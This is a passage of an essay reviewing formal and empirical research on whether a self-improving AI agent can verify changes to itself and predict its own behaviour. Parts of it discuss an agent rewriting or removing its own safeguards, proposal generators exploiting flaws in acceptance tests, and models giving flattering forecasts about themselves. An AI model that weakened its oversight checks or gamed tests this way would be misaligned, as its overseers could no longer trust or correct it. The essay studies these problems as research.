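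An agent that uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with ten extra layers of axioms can approve only ten generations this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, so the method doesn't suit an agent that hopes to improve itself indefinitely.

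### Tiling agents

Research on tiling agents concerns which properties an agent will choose to keep when it can modify itself, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses expected utility to study this because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Under the paper's modest definition of trust, an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

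Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that works out its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation. They assume that success depends only on what the agent does, not on the reasoning that produces it. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then another plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out everything it will do has no need to trust anyone.

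A later theorem in the paper covers an agent that decides one situation at a time. All it knows about its later acts is that its decision rule will produce them, which respects Vinge's principle. This agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent's choices must also not interfere with each other, which they can do even when its aims don't conflict. For example, an agent might receive $10 for pressing a green button on two occasions, $5 for pressing a red button on both, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, so it can end up with $5 even though it wanted $10 both times.

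Demski and colleagues worry most about the assumption that an agent, even without knowing which act its later self will choose, estimates the value of that act to be at least as high as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle.

These theorems identify conditions under which an agent has no reason to replace its decision rule. They don't measure how much more capable a later version will be, which a test for accepting improvements would also need to do. In *seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong post about his research, Demski writes that tiling results have a long way to go before they yield concrete advice on real problems. In a comment on the post, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough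 and require solutions that look less suspicious.

### Self-trust in logical induction

Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to reasoning about successors because it treats a reasoner as already knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, so thinking for longer could never teach it anything. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner without this defect, called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do, and revises them day by day as it computes.

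The definition treats those probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 70% is an offer to buy or sell the share at 70 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept overlooking some pattern that a trader could detect efficiently, the trader could get rich by betting on the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that programs of this kind exist, and that they come to trust their own later beliefs. Roughly,

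$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as the reasoner keeps running". *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the work, gives the case of a reasoner that currently thinks φ unlikely. If it learns that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it will now put the probability at no less than 95%. It doesn't need to know what argument will change its mind.

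The rough version fails for the sentence φ, "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that its later self will give φ a probability of exactly 0.5, it can work out that φ is false, so it should disagree with its later self. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a narrow band in which the condition counts partially, which gives the reasoner only limited precision about its later beliefs.

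If the proof system a logical inductor learns from is consistent, the inductor also comes to assign a high probability to the system producing no contradiction within any stated period, however long. This is a weaker form of trust than the one Löb's theorem rules out.

The self-trust theorem is less useful to A than its name suggests. It covers the same program after more computation, not a successor with a redesigned program. It also applies only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge poor bounds on how quickly the errors shrink, so it doesn't assure A that its beliefs next week will be reliable. They add that a logical inductor uses its resources inefficiently and isn't a method for making decisions.

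An agent may also trust a successor's beliefs without trusting its aims. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and three colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that used its future utility function could achieve maximum utility by changing that function to favor whatever was going to happen anyway.

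### Does more intelligence mean less predictability?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

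Yampolskiy's argument omits the conditions of the chess argument. His conclusion follows if he means that no person can predict every decision in a rich domain as fast as the system makes it. But a particular decision can still be predictable. For example, a superintelligence with only one legal move will play it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than guessing and that people can often predict outcomes. He also quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable.

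Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't support this, because safety can be a property of all the acts a system might take. For example, A's proof about its limiter covers every message the successor will ever send, without predicting any of them. Yampolskiy's proof also doesn't support his rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. A grandmaster may find a beginner's moves harder to predict than another grandmaster's.

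In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that intelligence generally trades off against predictability. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it deliberates. If a fairly simple algorithm could show for certain whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that algorithm on itself and learn the result before deliberating. They infer that no such algorithm can exist.

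The inference is mistaken because an agent can know that its act will be safe without knowing which act it will be. For example, A can be certain that it won't send eleven messages in a second and still have to deliberate about which ten to send. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend their starting assumption as intuitive and don't derive it from anything more basic. They also concede that the argument doesn't cover probabilistic forecasts, since a person can predict with some confidence that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

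They doubt that probabilistic forecasts will be good enough, though, partly because of a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system must share its structure, so whatever controlled an AI would be as complex as the AI and might be as hard to predict. The limiter is a counterexample, because it controls how fast A sends messages but contains no model of how A writes them.

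Vinge's principle doesn't imply the trade-off either. It compares a predictor with a more capable agent, but when an agent predicts itself, there is no difference in capability. Greater capability can even make results easier to predict. For example, each improvement to a chess program lets you predict more confidently that it will beat you.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a good objection to that last point: the bet is safe only if you know the program's goal. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. Its designers think it has learned to solve mazes, but when it is outside and has access to red paint, it starts painting the ground. Making this robot more capable would make it better at covering the ground in red and make its designers' predictions less accurate. A can read its successor's goals in the code if it wrote them there directly. But if A trains its successor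 as people now train AI systems, by adjusting it until it performs well, A could be confident that the successor will achieve its goals and still be wrong about what those goals are.

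## Whether an agent can tell in advance that a change will improve it

Suppose A has written its goals into its successor's code, so it has no doubt about what the successor will aim at. It still has to decide whether the successor will be better at achieving them. The most cautious policy is to make no change without a proof that it helps.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that follows this policy. The agent starts with one subroutine that acts in the world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the agent's hardware, its initial program, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It searches for a rewrite of the program and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility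 than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the agent carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its program only when it can prove that doing so is better than leaving the program alone and continuing to search, so it can pass over a small improvement if a better one is likely to follow. Suppose a rewrite available today would add 5 units of utility, but the machine can expect to find one tomorrow that adds 8, and waiting would lose 1. Waiting is then worth 7, so there is no valid proof that today's rewrite is better. Schmidhuber therefore calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial search method.

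Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Some improvements have no proof because the axioms are too weak. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind can't prove some true statements about arithmetic. Other improvements have proofs that are too long to find. Searching through all possible proofs in order of length takes exponentially longer as the proofs grow. At a billion candidates a second, checking every string of 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years. Schmidhuber's machine uses a better search method, trying out short programs that write proofs, but he accepts that a realistic machine can't benefit from improvements it can't prove within its time and memory. Löb's theorem creates a further obstacle if the rewritten program will itself act on proofs.

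Schmidhuber seems too quick to dismiss the worry about unprovable improvements on the grounds that humans couldn't do much with them either. Doctors adopt a drug because it worked in trials, without proving that it will work in the next patient. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that engineers of practical self-improving AI have likewise given up proof in favour of statistical tests. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, evaluates its changes by their benchmark results.

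### Rice's theorem

Neither proofs nor tests give an agent a procedure that always reaches a verdict and is always right. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no such procedure exists for a very large class of questions about programs. Take any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

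The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose some program could always tell whether another program outputs 1 when given the input 0. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 on input 0 exactly when p halts on x, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for every other property that the theorem covers.

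Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 instructions, or of its running time, such as stopping within 1,000 steps on the input 0. A program can check both of these examples.

### Certifiers

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a procedure that decides whether an agent should accept a change. They call it a certifier. It takes the text of the current program p and of a proposed replacement q, always halts, and outputs V(p, q), which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Let J(p) be the true score of p, which may be impossible to compute. The change is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A certifier is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. For all p and q,

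$$\text{sound:}\quad V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p)$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1$$

Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

The proof uses a simple score. J(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or never stops. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Given any certifier V, we can write a program q that calculates V(p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem lets q use its own text, and q always stops because V does. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

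The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also shows how to use a given certifier's code to construct a particular change that defeats it. Hiding that code from whoever proposes the changes makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

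As a certifier, the Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but it isn't complete. Moser and colleagues show that any such design misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every change that has a proof by working through all the proofs. No program can list every pair (p, q) in which q improves on p, because that would require recognising every p that scores 0, including those that run forever. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them to the list of proven changes and get the complete list of improvements, which no program can produce.

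With this simple score, though, the only missed improvements are those that replace a program that runs forever when the axioms can't prove that it does. If A knows that it currently outputs 0, every change that would make it output 1 has a proof, namely a record of the new program running. The loss is more serious for a score that requires success on every possible input, since no finite number of test runs can establish that.

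Zhang and colleagues have a similar theorem, which they call the incompleteness of foresight. They assume that a program's utility depends only on what it computes, and they fix a threshold that some programs reach and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every possible successor whether it reaches the threshold. They also prove that a program able to read and rewrite all of its own text can eventually turn itself into any other program, including ones below the threshold. In that second proof, the agent accepts every change regardless of merit, so the theorem doesn't show what a careful agent would become.

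They also suggest that an agent avoids this limit on foresight if something outside it selects the changes, although it then depends on an external judge. But Rice's theorem applies equally to a judge that is a program. An outside judge can wait and see how the successor performs, but that isn't foresight.

### Choosing from a list, or tossing coins

A might be satisfied with a procedure that picks one good change from a list of proposals, without judging every conceivable change. Moser and colleagues call this procedure a searcher. It receives the current program p and the code that generates the list, which may be endless, and it must halt and return either a proposal or "none". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement.

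This easier task is also impossible in general. Consider a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of p, which again scores 0. When q runs, it applies the searcher to this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If the searcher returns "none" or a copy of p, then q scores 1 and the searcher has missed an improvement.

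Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a certifier tosses coins and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. An ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of heads and tails (1,024 sequences for ten coins) and accept the change if at least half of the runs accept it. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which can't exist. So every certifier that tosses coins errs more than a third of the time on some pair. This argument doesn't establish how often it errs on the changes that A is likely to meet.

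### Scores with a time limit

The impossibility disappears if A uses a score that it can compute. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score that counts only what a program does within T steps. If A also limits the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one, a searcher can test them all and return the first that beats the current program. This searcher always halts, and it is sound and weakly complete for the bounded score. The contrary candidate doesn't break it. The searcher runs each candidate for up to T steps, so a candidate that runs the searcher inside itself can't finish within T steps, and its bounded score is 0.

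*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no agent can certify its own general intelligence, defined as good performance on a specified range of tasks within a fixed budget. The conclusion doesn't follow from that theorem alone, because the theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, and Majumdar's agents have to stay within their budgets. Moser and colleagues prove that an agent's expected score can be calculated exactly if the agent has a time limit at each step and its environment has finitely many steps, actions and observations, with probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The calculation may still be impractical, since ten possible observations at each of 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ histories to consider.

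A bounded score can also mislead. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes that each raise the bounded score and lower the true one. Suppose A has six tasks, its test stops after 100 steps per task, and the true score gives a correct answer the same credit however long it takes. At first A solves all six tasks but needs 101 steps for each, so it scores 0 on the test. Each change then lets A solve one task within 100 steps but causes it to fail another.

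| Changes accepted | Solved within 100 steps (bounded score) | Solved later | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A certifier that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three changes. A's recorded score rises steadily, but A can now do only half of what it could do at the start. In general, if A starts with 2k tasks and accepts k changes, its bounded score rises from zero to k while its true score halves. The construction involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the certifier.

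Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit. A limit of 200 steps would reveal the decline here, because A would score 6, then 5, 4 and 3. But the same kind of decline would go undetected at that limit if the slow answers took 201 steps. It is an open question how quickly such losses could grow if the proposals adapt to the testing schedule. The example proves that such drift is possible but does not show how common it is.

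### Improvement and limited data

Even with unlimited computing power, A might not have enough data to judge a change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that learns from examples and can also change the family of predictors it chooses from. In their example, a learner labels points on a line as plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial. The label can switch only once along the line if the polynomial has degree 1, and up to d times if it has degree d.

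A standard measure of a family's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, this is d + 1. A polynomial of degree 999 can therefore fit any labels on 1,000 different points, even labels chosen by coin toss. If A raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit to its examples, it may end up with a perfect fit that is useless for new points.

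Wang and colleagues call a family of predictors learnable if a large enough sample is very likely to lead the learner to a predictor almost as good as the best in the family. The sample size may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on where the examples come from. They prove that the family of all predictors an agent could reach under its own rule for changing itself is learnable if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. Limiting each change separately isn't enough. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between such families without limit might eventually reach every possible predictor.

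They also propose a two-gate rule for accepting changes. The agent sets some examples aside for validation and, before looking at them, fixes a large family of predictors with limited capacity. It accepts a change only if the new predictors all belong to that family and the error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is a margin for sampling error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ.

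Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, so the measured error has to fall by 5 points. If it falls from 30% to 25%, the true error was at least 28% before the change and is at most 27% after it. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least 1 point, so an agent whose true error starts at 30% can accept at most 20 changes if the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%. Halving ε takes about four times as many validation examples.

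The two-gate rule is consistent with the theorem about certifiers. It is incomplete, because it rejects improvements that are too small or lie outside the family, and it is sound only with high probability. The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one unchanging source, the loss from any error must be bounded, and the learner must choose the predictor that best fits its training data. If the agent changes several parts of itself at once, the limit has to cover everything the combined changes make reachable.

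An agent that crosses the boundary, so that its reachable family has unlimited capacity, loses the general guarantee but may still learn well from the data it encounters. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

The rule works only as long as the agent can't weaken it. If the agent can rewrite the two gates, it needs another rule to govern that change, then another to govern changes to that rule, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the regress. Zhang and colleagues argue that a program can eventually remove any safeguard in the part of its code that it can edit, so a guaranteed safeguard has to be somewhere the program can't write to.

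### How much the worst cases matter

The theorems about certifiers and searchers concern all possible changes, but A only has to judge the ones it considers. It would be unusual for A to propose a program that consults the certifier and does the opposite. Moser and colleagues accept that their impossibility theorems are about worst cases. They don't conclude that self-improvement is impossible, or that useful certifiers for restricted kinds of change are.

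I think the objection is right and can be taken further. For any finite list of proposed changes, there is a certifier that gives the correct verdict on every one, because a program can contain a table of the answers. With ten proposals, there are 1,024 possible tables, and one is correct. A has to find out which one, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that A can't.

A can also limit itself to changes that are easy to judge. It might, for instance, replace a sorting routine with a faster one after proving that both always give the same output. It could make many such changes safely, but it would give up others that might improve it far more. The value of a new learning method, for example, may depend on how it performs for years on problems that A hasn't met yet.

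How A finds its proposals also matters, because selection can make errors much more common among the changes that pass. Suppose A generates 1,000 useless changes and ten useful ones, and its test passes every useful change and 5% of the useless ones. About 60 changes will pass, and only one in six of them will be useful. The problem gets worse if the proposal generator learns what the test rewards. Moser and colleagues point out that it could learn this from querying the certifier, from past acceptances and rejections, or from a reviewer's comments. The generator can then produce changes that exploit flaws in the test, even if nobody has deliberately written a contrary program.

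The theorems rule out a universal method that never accepts a bad change and never misses a good one. A could still correctly judge 55% of the changes it considers, or 99%, and it can find out its accuracy only by measuring it.

### Improving and leading

As the chess ratings example showed, an agent can know how much it will improve without knowing whether it will lead. Even if it can prove that a change will help, it can't conclude that it will lead, because B may be changing too.

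An agent can also know that it will lead even if it can't judge any change. If B can't score above 80 on its present hardware and can't get more hardware, A can stay ahead by keeping its current program.

Most of the formal results leave out rivals. Moser and colleagues assign a score to a program, in a fixed environment if necessary. We could treat a rival, B, as part of agent A's environment, but A's score might then fall because B had rewritten itself, even though A hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues prove guarantees that require examples from an unchanging source, and B would not be one if it changed its behaviour in response to A. They acknowledge that data from a changing source would need different methods.

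An agent can lose its lead by being cautious about changes. If A accepts only changes that it can prove are improvements, it will never knowingly make itself worse. But B might adopt any change that passes a quick test, which could ruin B or let it overtake A while A is still looking for a proof.

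## How well present AI systems predict themselves

Researchers have to measure how accurately a particular agent predicts itself, because the theorems don't determine it. They have done this with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Developers can later change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

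A would want to predict what it will do in a given situation, whether it will succeed at a task, and how a change to its program will affect its behaviour. Most experiments concern the first two, but the few on the third come closest to A's problem.

### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of itself with another model's predictions of it. They recorded how the first model behaved and fine-tuned it to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to some prompt would begin with a vowel. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same records to predict the first. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, takes this to suggest that the first model had information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't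 reveal. Researchers call this privileged access. Binder and colleagues found it on simple tasks but not on complex ones or ones unlike the training examples.

Song et al. (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access without fine-tuning the models. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so they compared those probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" Across 21 models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models.

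This result suggests another explanation for Binder's. Models may predict other models better the more alike they are, and each model is most like itself. Similarly, your identical twin may predict you better than a stranger can, without any access to your thoughts. Jack Lindsey discusses this argument in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He still thinks a model can predict itself better than other models can, because it has access to the abstractions it has learned, but he doesn't think the experiments show any explicit awareness of how it processes information.

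Later tests have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder's comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Training helped, but neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also used training to improve self-prediction in three families of models, but found no consistent signs of privileged access.

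*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the main positive result. A model explained its own behaviour, and a separate model used the explanation to predict what the first would do. These explanations helped more than explanations by outside models, even when the outside models were stronger. However, the outside models came from different families, so a closely related model might have done equally well.

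In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict a model's behaviour from a sample of its reasoning. The forecasters predicted better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they performed well only if they started as copies of the model they were predicting. So a model may contain useful information about its own behaviour that questioning it doesn't reveal, and anyone with a copy of the model could use that information.

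### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

A model can also predict itself fairly well by knowing how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The model then had to forecast those rates. The scores below are correlations between forecast and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

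| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, given its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
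| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself did not produce more accurate forecasts than asking it about AI agents in general, and it made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the test forecast rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Self-forecasts based on the exact questions added a little information beyond what the average behaviour of other models provided, but this could reflect careful reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. The larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, though the data were too noisy to rule out a modest advantage.

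Other experiments test whether a model can detect its own internal states, which might help it predict itself. Lindsey altered the internal activity of Claude models to represent some concept, then asked whether they detected an injected thought, and sometimes they did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) added trials that left the internal activity unchanged but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two open models that had passed the original test reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

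In a related type of experiment, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers shuffled the labels before the calculation, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

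### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, in that its average estimate was higher than its success rate. But most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve than for those they could not.

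In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, and told it how its earlier attempts had gone. By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models made decisions close to those that would maximize expected utility given their own estimates, but earned less than they could have because those estimates were too high.

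Models make larger errors when predicting their own performance on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The table's last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

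| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the attempt | Telling successes from failures, before the attempt | The same, after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models did slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution leads the model to give less weight to how hard the task is.

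Errors this large can reverse a decision. Suppose A is again considering a rewrite worth 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails. With a 77% chance of success, the expected utility is 3.1, and A should go ahead. With a 22% chance, it is −13.4.

Overconfidence on its own is fairly easy to correct. If A knows its estimates are usually 40 points too high, it can lower them. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction cut the typical gap between estimated and actual success rates to about one percentage point. But lowering all the estimates doesn't help A work out *which* of its rewrites will fail.

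Estimates made partway through a task aren't much more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. On the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Near the end, when there was little left to predict, confidence became a much better guide to success.

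Overconfidence doesn't consistently shrink as models become more capable. On Barkan and colleagues' short tasks, it fell as Claude models became more capable, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In a third experiment, on longer tasks, every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident as it worked. The GPT and Claude models in these studies now have more capable successors, which may do better.

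Training can reduce this overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learned, from records of whether their attempts eventually succeeded, to estimate their chance of success at every step. After this training, a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early sign of the outcome. Poor training is a more likely explanation for the original overconfidence than the theorems about self-prediction, which don't imply that an agent's errors will nearly all be in the same direction.

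### Predicting the effects of further training

There is much less evidence about whether a model can predict how training will change it. In the most direct test, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked three models whether fine-tuning them on one trait would increase, decrease or not change another. The models were right 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, as an outside forecaster, was right 64% of the time. Both results are only modestly better than guessing at random between "increase" and "decrease", which would be right at most half the time.

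The size of a change is harder to predict. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for forecasting unwanted side effects of fine-tuning without doing the fine-tuning. In one test, the method predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23% of the time, but after training it appeared 63% of the time. The warning would still have been useful, because simpler checks of the training data found no risk.

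Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, making the description out of date. Suppose a model gives in to objections 30% of the time, and its developers fine-tune it to report that figure. If the fine-tuning raises the true rate to 45%, the model will report the old rate. Blandfort and Pawar observed this kind of shift when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. More rounds of measuring and training might make the report match the behaviour, but their experiment doesn't establish that.

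Models are better at forecasting how another model's training will go once it has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting no further change and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth measures of error, and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), they scored 0.43 and 0.13. Showing a forecaster how related runs had gone cut its error on the smooth curves by 39%, so A might forecast its next rewrite better if it kept good records of earlier ones. But no forecaster could reliably identify the runs that would fail, which are the ones A would most want to avoid.

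All these forecasts cover at most one round of training. If A predicted the direction of a change correctly 60% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 0.6% chance of being right ten times in a row. No experiment here checks a model's initial forecasts as it rewrites itself over many rounds.

### Is partial introspection the right verdict?

Zhang and colleagues review earlier experiments and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge limited to particular areas. They judge that models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably. The experiments above support all three judgements.

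In the experiments in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, no better than chance and no better than other models judged it. The review by Zhang and colleagues therefore overstates models' ability when it says they can precisely predict their own temperature.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves poorly partly because of how they are built. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can't read its weights, and there are far too many of them to fit into the text it can process at once. It therefore lacks the complete description of itself that Zhang and colleagues require for full introspection. But this doesn't explain the poor forecasts, since training has improved forecasts without giving models access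 to their weights. Access wouldn't be enough either, because a program can contain its own complete text and still have no quick way to work out what it will do.

An agent can often predict its behaviour from records of what it and similar agents have done, without examining its own workings. But a rival with the same records can do the same, and in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments a separate model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did.

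## From limits on prediction to uncertainty about relative standing

A's future relative standing depends on A, B and the other agents, and on discoveries and accidents that could help or harm any of them. All of these are hard to predict, but step 4 of the insurance argument also requires A to be seriously unsure whether it will end up strong or weak. A might be unable to predict the details and still know the outcome, just as someone watching Deep Blue play chess might not foresee its moves but still know who will win.

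### Rivals who try to predict each other

Suppose A has two data centres, and each day A can guard only one and B can attack only one. A wants to guard the one B attacks, and B wants to attack the unguarded one, so each would gain a lot by predicting its rival.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that rational players in a contest like this may never learn to predict each other, however long they play. Their example is matching pennies. Every day, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize; otherwise, A buys B one. If the prize is always a dollar, the only stable outcome is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next move, but each can correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads.

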